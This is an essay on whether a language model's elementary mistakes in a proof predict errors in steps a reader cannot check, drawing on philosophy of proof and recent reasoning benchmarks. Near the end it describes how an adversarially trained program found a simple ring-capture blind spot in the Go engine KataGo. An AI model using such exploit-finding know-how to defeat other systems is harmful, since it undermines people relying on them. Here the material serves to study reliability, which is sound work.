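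The article on his own subject is the only one the reader could check, so it is his best guide to the others until he learns how they differ. Different reporters probably wrote the two articles, but the same editors approved both, and he has no reason to think they were more careful about Palestine. Crichton's case is also stronger than one based on a single error, because his reader finds many and has presumably had the same experience before.

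Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Outside the Laboratory* gives a reason to think one failure might reveal a wider one. He imagines an economist with a PhD who buys a lottery ticket every week, and asks whether the economist understands expected value or has only learned to do certain kinds of algebra when his profession calls for it. Yudkowsky has the same worry about scientists who ask for evidence at work but not at home, because they may be following the rules of the laboratory as a social convention. He doubts their opinions even in their own field, especially on controversial questions that neither massive evidence nor convention has settled. If a model's algebra is a habit of this kind, it is most likely to go wrong on unfamiliar steps, which may well be the ones nobody can check.

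But the economist may just enjoy lotteries, and many excellent scientists have had foolish ideas. Scott Alexander's *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) defends such people. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on Bible codes, and Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, thought vitamin C cured almost everything. Alexander imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half of the hypotheses are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and probably still would be if only 1% of the hypotheses were true.

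The box is valuable because people can test what comes out of it. If only 1% of its hypotheses are true, an untested one is 99% likely to be false. Alexander's argument gives the mathematician a good reason to spend a month checking an ingenious construction in step 24, even though the model is careless with signs, but no reason to believe the construction before she has checked it.

A different defence applies to people and programs whose skill lies mostly in judgments they cannot explain. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a search through possible continuations with a neural network's estimate of how promising each position was. A person can follow the continuations but not the reasons behind the estimate. If AlphaGo had printed a few continuations to support a move and an expert had refuted one, the move might still have been excellent, because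 the estimate drew on a huge number of games. Similarly, a Go master who played only moves he could justify in words would probably play worse.

This defence is good when the unexplained judgment has a strong record. Such a record is easy to establish in Go, because every game has a winner. The defence is less useful for proofs, because the reader wants the reasons. If step 7 fails and the conclusion depends on it, the model's judgment may still be good evidence that the theorem is true, but the mathematician still has no proof.

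### Trusting a computation nobody can follow

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that no one could read in full, and mathematicians had to decide whether to accept it. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand configurations of regions and argued by hand that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, in more than a thousand hours of calculation, that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them.

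Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem had changed their concept of proof, since they were relying on an empirical belief that the computer used to prove it was reliable. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Simon then starts to write that the proof of some lemma is too long to include but that he has verified it, and later he does the same for whole theorems. The other Martians find proofs for many of these results and accept the rest because Simon says so. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, and differs only in how good the evidence of reliability is. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is merely how people check it, so the computer had changed the method of checking but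 not the concept of proof.

Simon is more like a modern language model than like the computer of 1976, which ran a program that people had written for one purpose and could inspect. The Martians' trust in him is also reasonable to the extent that they have since proved the results he left unproved, because those proofs give him a track record in Goldman's sense.

In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part of the four-colour proof that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they repaired it. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a formally verified version based on theirs in 2005. The theorem therefore held despite an error in the part of its original proof that people could read. But this only weakly supports the local-failure view, because people wrote the readable part and a computer did the rest,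 so there was little reason to expect the same defect in both. There is more reason to expect it with a language model, which writes both parts of its proofs.

Paul Humphreys defined the problem in general terms in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. A long algebraic step in a model's reasoning can stop being opaque when someone finds a shorter route, but the billions of arithmetical operations the model used to produce it are probably essentially opaque to everybody.

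Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can nevertheless be justified in believing the result of an opaque process, provided that the process is reliable. They called this view computational reliabilism and based it on Goldman's general theory of justification. They wrote about computer simulations, and named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

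- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the result survives changes to the model
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Not all of this applies to an AI-written proof. A language model isn't solving a known set of equations, so there is nothing obvious to verify it against. The mathematician can get something like robustness analysis by asking the model to write the proof again in different words. She can also look at the model's history, but she has to decide which part of it is relevant.

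Philosophers call this the generality problem, a long-standing objection to reliabilism. Suppose a model is right in 99% of its algebraic steps, 90% of its complete proofs and 60% of its new constructions. Reliabilism doesn't determine which of these success rates applies to step 24. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado (2019) made a related argument that people may accept a stranger's word by default, but trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Durán's chapter *Beyond Transparency* has since extended computational reliabilism to machine learning, with a longer list of indicators that includes formal methods, performance measures and the competence of the experts involved. These indicators may help someone decide whether to trust a system in general, but they are less help with step 24 unless somebody has measured performance on steps of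 that kind.

### Which inferences survive the move from people to models?

People often reveal what they don't know. As Schneier and Sanders point out, someone who makes calculus mistakes will also tend to say "I don't know" when asked about calculus, while a language model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

A person who often admits when she doesn't know gives more reliable answers than a model that always answers, even if they know equally much. Suppose each knows the answer to 60% of a set of hard questions. When the person doesn't know, she says so four times out of five and otherwise guesses wrong. She answers 68% of the questions, and about 88% of her answers are right. The model answers every question, and 60% of its answers are right. A reader who takes a confident answer from a model to mean what it would mean from a colleague will trust the model too much, even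 before any error has appeared.

Exams and credentials may be weaker evidence of competence for models than for people. An economics degree shows that its holder knows more than the exams covered, because few people could pass them without also knowing many simpler things. Schneier and Sanders doubt that this holds for models. They write that a business that wants a model's help must check that the model understands what makes a product profitable, and must also be sure that it won't forget what money is. If they are right, a model's success on hard questions doesn't guarantee that it will get the easy steps right, so a mathematician checking a model's proof cannot skip the routine algebra just because the rest looks brilliant.

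On Schneier and Sanders's account, a bizarre mistake is also weaker evidence of a deeper problem when a model makes it than when a person does. People rarely make random, incomprehensible errors, and those who do often have a more serious problem, so others tend to keep them out of decision-making positions. A mathematician who saw a respected colleague write something absurd in a proof might wonder whether he was ill. If models sometimes write absurd things in otherwise sound work, the same absurdity is less reason to doubt the rest, because its likelihood ratio is much closer to 1. But this does not excuse the model's overall error rate, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI systems should make decisions only in applications that suit their abilities.

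They also warn against exaggerating the contrast between models and people. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls. Researchers can measure whether model errors really are scattered evenly across subjects.

Unlike human witnesses, models don't get tired or annoyed. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly, in slightly different ways, and combining the answers. The mathematician could ask for step 24 ten times, each time in a new conversation. If the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong. If all ten agree, she has to ask, as Goldman does about the guru's followers, whether the answers would have been any less likely to agree if the step were false.

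## What kind of mistakes do strong models make in simple logic?

The sign error in step 7 may be a slip, or the model may have the rule for signs wrong. The error looks the same either way, so someone has to test the model on the same step under other conditions to find out which it was. This works best in a subject where the answer is beyond dispute, such as propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", where a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows from a few premises.

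*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a test built mostly from problems of this kind. Its 15 tasks ask models to write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. The statements use letters such as A and B in place of any subject matter, so remembered theorems are of little use. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released since late 2024, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

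### Good plans, faulty proofs

For the easier problems, models write their proofs in NDL, a language whose full description fits into a short prompt. It has 24 inference rules. For example, one rule derives A from "A and B", and another derives B. A program then checks the proof line by line.

An ordinary checker rejects a proof for any deviation from the rules. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in clear English, but its formal proof failed early because it grouped "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r", when the prompt had specified "p and (q and r)". Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that repairs errors like this one and continues until it reaches a substantive error, such as a conclusion that does not follow. It supplies missing semicolons, treats "not not A" as A, and even accepts the rule for the left half of an "and" where the model needed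 the rule for the right half.

| Model | 400 easier problems, strict checker | 400 easier problems, lenient checker | 300 harder problems, lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 37% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% |

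On the easier problems, the lenient checker raised scores by 19 percentage points on average. The weakest models gained little because they rarely had the right idea, and the strongest gained little because their scores were already high. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are considerably better at finding an argument than at writing it out correctly. If the same is true of ordinary mathematics, a clumsy line in the part of a proof that people can check is weak evidence against the idea behind the proof.

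This may be too generous to the models, because, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge, a model that can't follow a few clearly stated rules, with examples in front of it, has arguably failed at a sort of reasoning. The plans are also sometimes wrong. In one problem, GPT-5 had to derive "A and C" from four premises, and A was the hard part. Its plan dealt at length with C but only briefly with A, and the checker rejected the proof at the point where it needed A.

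### Steps that the model itself rejects

The harder problems use a simpler language in which every inference has the same form, "p from" up to five earlier statements. The limit of five is there because some OpenAI models had "proved" theorems in one line by citing all the premises at once. This language has no rules for a model to mix up, so most of the errors that strong models make in it are errors of logic. In its proof for problem 96, GPT-5.2 wrote

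`A15 from a16-or-a15`

where the name on the right stands for "A16 or A15". This is like concluding that it is snowing from the fact that it is raining or snowing. In problem 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which is the textbook fallacy of affirming the consequent. The premise just before that one was "if not A4 then not A10", from which A4 would have followed, so the model may only have cited the wrong line. But that explanation does not work everywhere. The same model also derived a contradiction from A6 and "not A7".

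Arkoudas and Batzoglou then picked one faulty step from every proof in which one of nine top models had made a logical error, 928 steps in all, and asked the model that had written each step whether its conclusion followed. Every time, the model answered that it did not and gave an appropriate counterexample. The models also rated each question's difficulty from 1 (trivial) to 5, and no model's average reached 2.

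These errors were slips, because the model not only rejected all 928 steps but also supplied counterexamples, which a model that answered "no" to everything could not have done. The steps are small by design, with at most five premises each, so a model that recognises its errors in them may still miss errors in a step that a mathematician cannot check.

To compare models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an Epistemic Stability Index, which measures how far a model's judgements in one task agree with its judgements in another. Here it compares the proofs a model writes with its answers about single steps. If f is the share of its proofs that contain a step it rejects when asked about the step alone, the index is

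ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6

The score ranges from 0, for a model that contradicts itself in every proof, to 1, for a model that never does. It uses a logarithm, so the first few contradictions lower the score more than later ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.62, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.27.

GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 reflects 58 proofs out of 300, or 19%, that conflict with its own judgements. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the count is 161, or 54%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take 0.62 to mean that nearly 40% of GPT-5.2's proofs conflict with its judgements, but this overlooks the logarithm used to calculate the score.

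### Is a slip better news than a gap?

If our mathematician could show that the wrong sign in step 7 was a slip, a defender of the proof could argue that the model can apply the rules for signs, so the error is no reason to think that it has misunderstood the algebra, let alone the construction in step 24. Slips are also easier to repair, because a model can often find one if someone shows it the steps one at a time, whereas it will probably defend an error that comes from having a rule wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou grant this advantage but still prefer systems whose judgements agree with one another.

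A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion. When a model has a rule wrong, people can look for the steps that use it. They cannot find slips this way, because slips occur on steps the model is able to perform, so a list of its abilities does not show where the next error will be. On this view, long hidden reasoning is the most dangerous kind. In the harder problems, GPT-5.2 made about 0.92 logical errors per hundred lines, the lowest rate of the nine models. If errors occurred independently on each line at that rate, a hundred lines would be free of them 40% of the time, and five hundred lines only 1%.

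But the errors cluster in certain proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least 1,046 logical errors in its 300 proofs, an average of three to four per proof. Yet 72% of the proofs were correct, so all the errors were in the other 28%, which had about twelve each on average. If the errors had been scattered at random over proofs of similar length, only about 3% of the proofs would have had none. A proof by this model that contains one such error therefore probably has more, as the common-cause view predicts.

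The common cause of these mistakes is unclear. Arkoudas and Batzoglou blame the load of writing a whole proof, under which a model fails to apply knowledge it has. The model may instead have been unable to find a proof. The best models solve almost all of the problems that only require following a chain of implications, but no model solved even 40% of the "subset-cardinality" problems, in which some premises together require many of the letters to be true and others together allow only a few. These problems are not especially large, but no small group of premises contradicts itself, so the model has to find a counting argument that covers all of them. A model that cannot find this argument still has to write something, and it may assert the line it needs and cite a premise that does not support it. Such a step would be a slip, because the model can identify the error, but it would also result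 from a missing ability.

The counts above fit both explanations, but the difference matters to the mathematician. If the model lost track of a sign because the proof was long, the error casts doubt on every long stretch of calculation. If it made an unjustified claim in step 7 because it could not find a way to the theorem, it has probably done the same in the hidden steps, most likely in the hardest one. For evidence of which happened, she can check whether the error helped the argument. A wrong sign that produces exactly the result the argument needs is more worrying than one that makes the theorem harder to reach.

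### Bad reasoning with the right answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that strong models can be poor at noticing flawed reasoning. They took school and competition mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. They deleted a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

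All nine models solved the original problems at least 94.7% of the time. When they graded the damaged solutions, o1 was right 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best grader, 83.4%. But the models caught at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the answer and the reasoning were wrong.

One of the circular solutions is to a problem about a boy who has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It justifies the answer of 20 trucks by citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of working it out. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. A charitable teacher might also give it full marks, since it does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60. Some of the models' failures may therefore come from a different standard of strictness, although the instructions explained, with examples, that such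 reasoning was flawed.

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly, a gap of about six percentage points. The adults were close to chance at noticing a missing step. The comparison with the models somewhat favours the adults, because they saw only items based on the easier, grade-school problems.

Sun and colleagues think the models do so badly because they tend to work out the answer, see that it matches, and then excuse flaws in the reasoning before it. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had approved and changed the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning as it was. The models reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts. They were right to reject a wrong answer, but the reasoning had been just as bad when they approved it, so their verdicts must have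 depended heavily on the answer. Changing only the models' internal representation of the answer had a similar effect.

ProofGrid gave the models a single step with no final answer to confirm, while Sun and colleagues gave them a whole solution that ended in a correct answer that they could confirm. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The flaws also differ in kind, since a missing step cannot be shown to a model as a separate line. All nine models did poorly on missing steps but mostly detected circular arguments.

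ProofGrid contains a test between the two, in which models must find the first error in a complete formal proof. Gemini 3.0 Pro found it in 91% of the incorrect proofs and GPT-5.2 in only 64%, although GPT-5.2 had recognised all 58 of its own faulty steps when it saw them alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used different errors for this test, which they inserted into computer-generated proofs. But the result suggests that a model can miss an error among many correct lines even when there is no answer to mislead it.

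If the mathematician wants a model to review the ten steps she cannot check, she should therefore show it one step at a time and leave out the theorem. Otherwise it may approve a step only because it treats the theorem as true. She would still miss errors of omission in the proof.

### Tedious tasks and familiar puzzles

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that can be made longer without becoming harder, such as counting words, evaluating logical formulas and planning trips. In most cases, scores fell as the tasks got longer. The reasoning model o1 counted six different words in a paragraph almost perfectly, but it scored below 40% on as few as three words when the paragraphs were more than ten times as long. One explanation Malek and colleagues offer is that small errors accumulate over many steps, even when the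 model's approach is correct.

They also collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make it trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some ingenuity. The altered version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon. The models did well on the originals but poorly on the trivial versions, where they often repeated reasoning from the original.

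Every model did better when Malek and colleagues rewrote the trivial puzzles with football fans in place of chameleons, so neither length nor a missing ability can explain this failure. The errors were slips in the sense used here, but they weren't random. They recurred whenever the wording did, like the software faults that Littlewood described. A hidden step in a proof could go wrong in the same way if it resembles a famous argument but differs in one condition, and a reader probably couldn't predict this from a wrong sign in step 7.

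Rewording had an even larger effect in Blocksworld, a planning test in which a model has to rearrange a stack of blocks. One version renames everything in the puzzle. Models from before o1 solved up to 62.6% of the original problems but under 5% of the renamed ones, even though Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) confirmed in *Certify What You Plant* that both sets have exactly the same structure.

Juran and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many steps logic problems require. Test designers often build a problem from a proof of, say, five steps and label it "depth 5", but the problem may have other proofs. Juran and colleagues computed which steps every possible proof must contain, given a fixed set of inference rules. Depth-5 problems in the ProofWriter dataset had an average of 4.7 such steps, while those in FLD×2, another widely used dataset, had about two. A model that fails or solves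 a depth-5 problem in FLD×2 may therefore have been tested on something much simpler than five-step reasoning.

ProofGrid mostly avoids this problem because it grades the proof that a model writes. On one of its harder problems, an automatic theorem prover produced a proof with 16 lemmas, while four of the language models all found the same eight-step proof.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

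In Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper, which Marcus used in his case against language models, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size. They reported that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain size. Critics disputed what these failures meant, replying that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the models might have run out of room to write their answers. One reply, by Opus and Lawsen, began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate. Malek and colleagues still saw a similar decline in their own tasks.

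Even a fair version of the experiment would not show what caused the collapse. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. It takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 4,095 with twelve. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time and the twelve-disc puzzle 2% of the time. Its score would collapse even though it understood the puzzle equally well at both sizes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou excluded such puzzles from ProofGrid because these puzzles test bookkeeping more than reasoning.

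That counters the charge that the models do not understand the puzzle, but it would not reassure someone who needs a correct proof of four thousand steps. Marcus's complaint about reliability still holds despite the flaws in Apple's experiment.

Sébastien Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, says that the company's models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem. He may well be right about the puzzles, but his claim does not hold for simple reasoning in general, because GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, was among those that approved flawed solutions in the study by Sun and colleagues.

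### Which of these failures have gone?

Some mistakes have almost disappeared. GPT-4o scored 15% at counting how often a letter occurred in a short paragraph, and o1 scored 100%. o3-mini failed more than half the time on easy proofs in propositional logic, even when the lenient checker graded them, while the best models now get nearly all of them right. Badly formed proofs are also becoming rare, at least from some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only three minor syntax errors in its 300 harder proofs.

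Since o1, models have become less likely to approve bad reasoning that leads to a right answer, but the newest ones tested still do it. Sun and colleagues suspect that some developers may have found a remedy, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were better than other models at noticing shuffled steps and missing premises. Claude Fable 5 still approved about one in six flawed solutions.

Some gaps in ability also remained in the newest models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested. Besides the counting problems, they asked for proofs in a Hilbert system, which has only three axiom patterns and one rule of inference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% of these with lenient checking, and the next best model, GPT-5.2, solved 39%. Of ten leading models, only those two proved "if A then not not A". The other eight certainly treat that statement as true elsewhere, so their failure is a slip if the ability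 in question is knowing the fact, but a gap if it is building the proof.

Some newer models make logical errors less often in longer proofs. GPT-5 made about 4.0 per hundred lines, GPT-5.1 about 2.0 and GPT-5.2 about 0.9, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both made 2.5. ProofGrid's results do not cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released and which may make errors less often still. A lower error rate does not make a proof safer if the proof is also longer by the same factor, since a model that makes half as many errors per line but writes twice as many lines makes about as many errors in total.

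## Do failures on easy tasks predict failures on hard ones?

Models that make fewer elementary errors usually fail less on advanced problems too. GPT-5.2, for example, makes fewer logical errors per line than GPT-5 and solves more of the hard problems. But our mathematician has one proof by one model, and she needs to know whether that model is more likely than usual to fail at a hard step when it has failed at an easy one. The answer can be no even if models that are better at easy tasks are always better at hard ones.

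Suppose four models each attempt 100 pairs of tasks, with one easy task and one hard task in each pair. The figures are invented.

| Model | Easy tasks failed | Hard tasks solved | Hard task solved when the easy one failed | Hard task solved when the easy one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
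| D | 10 | 70 | 7 of 10 | 63 of 90 |
| All four | 100 | 160 | 30 of 100 | 130 of 300 |

Success rates on easy and hard tasks both rise from model A to model D and are perfectly correlated across the models, but the correlation within each model is zero. Model C, for example, solves half of its hard tasks whether or not it has just failed the easy one.

No single model does worse on hard tasks after failing an easy one, but in the pooled results the success rate on hard tasks is 30% after an easy failure instead of 43%. This is because the easy failures come mostly from the weaker models, which also do badly on hard tasks. If the mathematician doesn't know which of the four models wrote her proof, a sign error is evidence that it was one of the weaker ones, so it should lower her trust in the hidden steps. If she knows that model C wrote it, she learns nothing more about those steps from the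 error. A newly released model falls between these two cases, because she knows which model it is but not yet how good it is.

### One general ability, or several?

Developers and independent testers publish models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Researchers often use factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human test results, to look for a few hidden factors that would explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for.

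Early studies disagreed on whether language models have one general ability or several. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that separated the abilities of 29 models into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac then found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because factor analysis needs more diverse tests than researchers have been using.

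More recent analyses mostly find one large factor, sometimes with smaller ones. The large factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). It accounts for almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also found up to two further factors that stood out from chance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reported 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The figure for human test-takers is typically 40–60%.

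These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so in a sample that covers several years, older models tend to do worse than newer ones on every task. When Krakauer compared only models released around the same time, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among those from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The decline might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the last group has only four models.

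Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about its own figures. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and correlations were nearly as high across subjects as within them. The Yale Review claims that in AI systems, skill at one thing does not predict skill at similar things. If that claim is about which models are better than others, it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. It could still be true of a single model's strengths and weaknesses.

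Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

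The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, a general component explained about half the variation, and a much smaller second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, which had focused on coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms that Claude models do better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall scores predict, though the gap in mathematics may be closing.

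Even a deep world would not settle what a sign error means for the rest of a proof. In the one-factor model that *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out, a score on an item is

score = loading × general ability + noise

The loading measures how strongly the item depends on general ability, and the noise is specific to the item. Once we know a model's general ability, only the noise can vary, and the noise on one item is unrelated to the noise on another. This is the situation in the table above. So someone could believe in a single general ability and still hold the local-failure view about any model with a long record.

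Most of these analyses also use a model's average score on each benchmark, which hides any tendency for errors to occur together in one piece of work. The clustering of errors in ProofGrid's proofs is compatible with benchmark scores having any number of factors.

### Are the easy tasks safe?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They used surveys to estimate how many people would fail each question, and placed all the questions on a single scale of human difficulty from 0 to 100.

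With few exceptions, the models scored lower on questions that people find harder. But they also failed at very simple questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

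Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and starts to treat it as a calculator. The model then gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, but gets it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead.

A model can fail easy questions even when it can answer hard ones, but this doesn't show whether its easy and hard failures are connected. Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones, and we pair each easy question with a hard one on the same topic. If the failures are independent, we should expect the model to fail both questions in about six pairs. If every topic with an easy failure also has a hard failure, it fails both in ten. A graph of scores against difficulty looks the same in both cases, but the chance of a hard failure after an easy one is 60% in the first and 100% in the second. The pairs would also need careful matching,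 because some topics are harder throughout.

Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of similar failures by models newer than those of 2023, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they call the examples anecdotal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot reliably tell the time.

### Problems that models rate as easy

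If people's sense of difficulty is an imperfect guide, the mathematician might ask the model which steps it finds difficult and concentrate on those. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would work.

Akimitsu gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. Each problem had a second version with a short added passage that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. The Yale Review describes a simpler trick of this kind, in which a question about how many kiwis a boy has picked includes the detail that five were rather small. On the economics exam, the extra passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

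In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the problems by each model's rating of the version without the extra passage. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model's difficulty rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% | 26% |
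| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% | 17% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% | 16% |

The models' difficulty ratings identified the hardest problems but were otherwise poor predictors of accuracy. The models were no more accurate on the problems they rated easiest than on those they rated next easiest. Across all problems, the correlation between difficulty rating and accuracy was only −0.185.

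The passage also did the most damage where the models had rated the problem as easy. Part of this pattern is arithmetical, because a model that always fails a problem cannot get worse at it. Even without the passage, the model never solved the problem in 42% of cases in the hardest group, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu dropped these cases, the trend became about a quarter weaker and only marginally significant. The share of correct answers lost is less affected by these cases, because they have no correct answers to lose, and it still falls from 26% in the easiest group to 16% in the hardest.

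A mathematician who checks only the steps a model labels difficult could therefore miss errors in the steps it labels routine. She couldn't rely on inconsistencies in the writing to find them either. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in about 85% of responses, with or without the extra passage. The models mostly made an error at some point and then reasoned consistently from it.

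The experiment gives some support to the local-failure view, since one irrelevant passage made a model fail at a problem it could otherwise solve. But a long proof contains much that is irrelevant to any given step, including the hidden ones. If irrelevant material caused the sign error, it could cause errors in the hidden steps too.

### Words that people find and models miss

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared models with people on the New York Times Spelling Bee. Players get seven letters and find as many words as they can using only those letters, one of which must appear in every word. They tested 39 combinations of model and settings on 58 puzzles and compared the results with those of 10,000 human players per puzzle.

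People found the word "data" 91% of the time, while the models found it 6% of the time. The models also missed "papa", "momma" and "illicit" more than 95% of the time, although most people found them. Language models know these words. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models favour typical letter sequences and so miss words with doubled or repeated letters, but they did not test this.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Thirty of the 39 configurations used fairly small Qwen3 models, and even the best of those found only 23% of the words in an average puzzle. The human players could also use hints. But the weak models don't explain the whole result. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations had 195 chances to find it, and a 94% miss rate means they found it only 12 times. Even if all 12 successes came from the nine configurations of the stronger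 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, those nine would still have missed it 33 times out of 45. Yet the best GPT-5-mini configuration found 68% of all words.

Task difficulty for humans correlated only loosely with task difficulty for models, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. A reader who predicted a model's errors from her own sense of difficulty would do better than chance, but not by much.

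These errors were also omissions. None of the configurations used a forbidden letter in its final list, so someone who checked each word against that rule would not notice that "data" was missing. A proof by cases can fail in the same way if every case it discusses is correct but it leaves one out.

### A blind spot in Go

The clearest example of an elementary weakness in a very strong system comes from the board game Go. After AlphaGo, Go programs kept improving until the best were far stronger than any human. In 2022 researchers trained another program to find situations in which KataGo, one of the best, would blunder, and it found a very simple one.

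In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A decent amateur can see the danger, and one amateur who had learned the trick repeatedly beat top programs without a computer's help during the games.

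KataGo could lose a ring of stones and still judge ordinary positions at a superhuman level. So a model can have an elementary blind spot and still have excellent judgement, which supports the view that failures are local.

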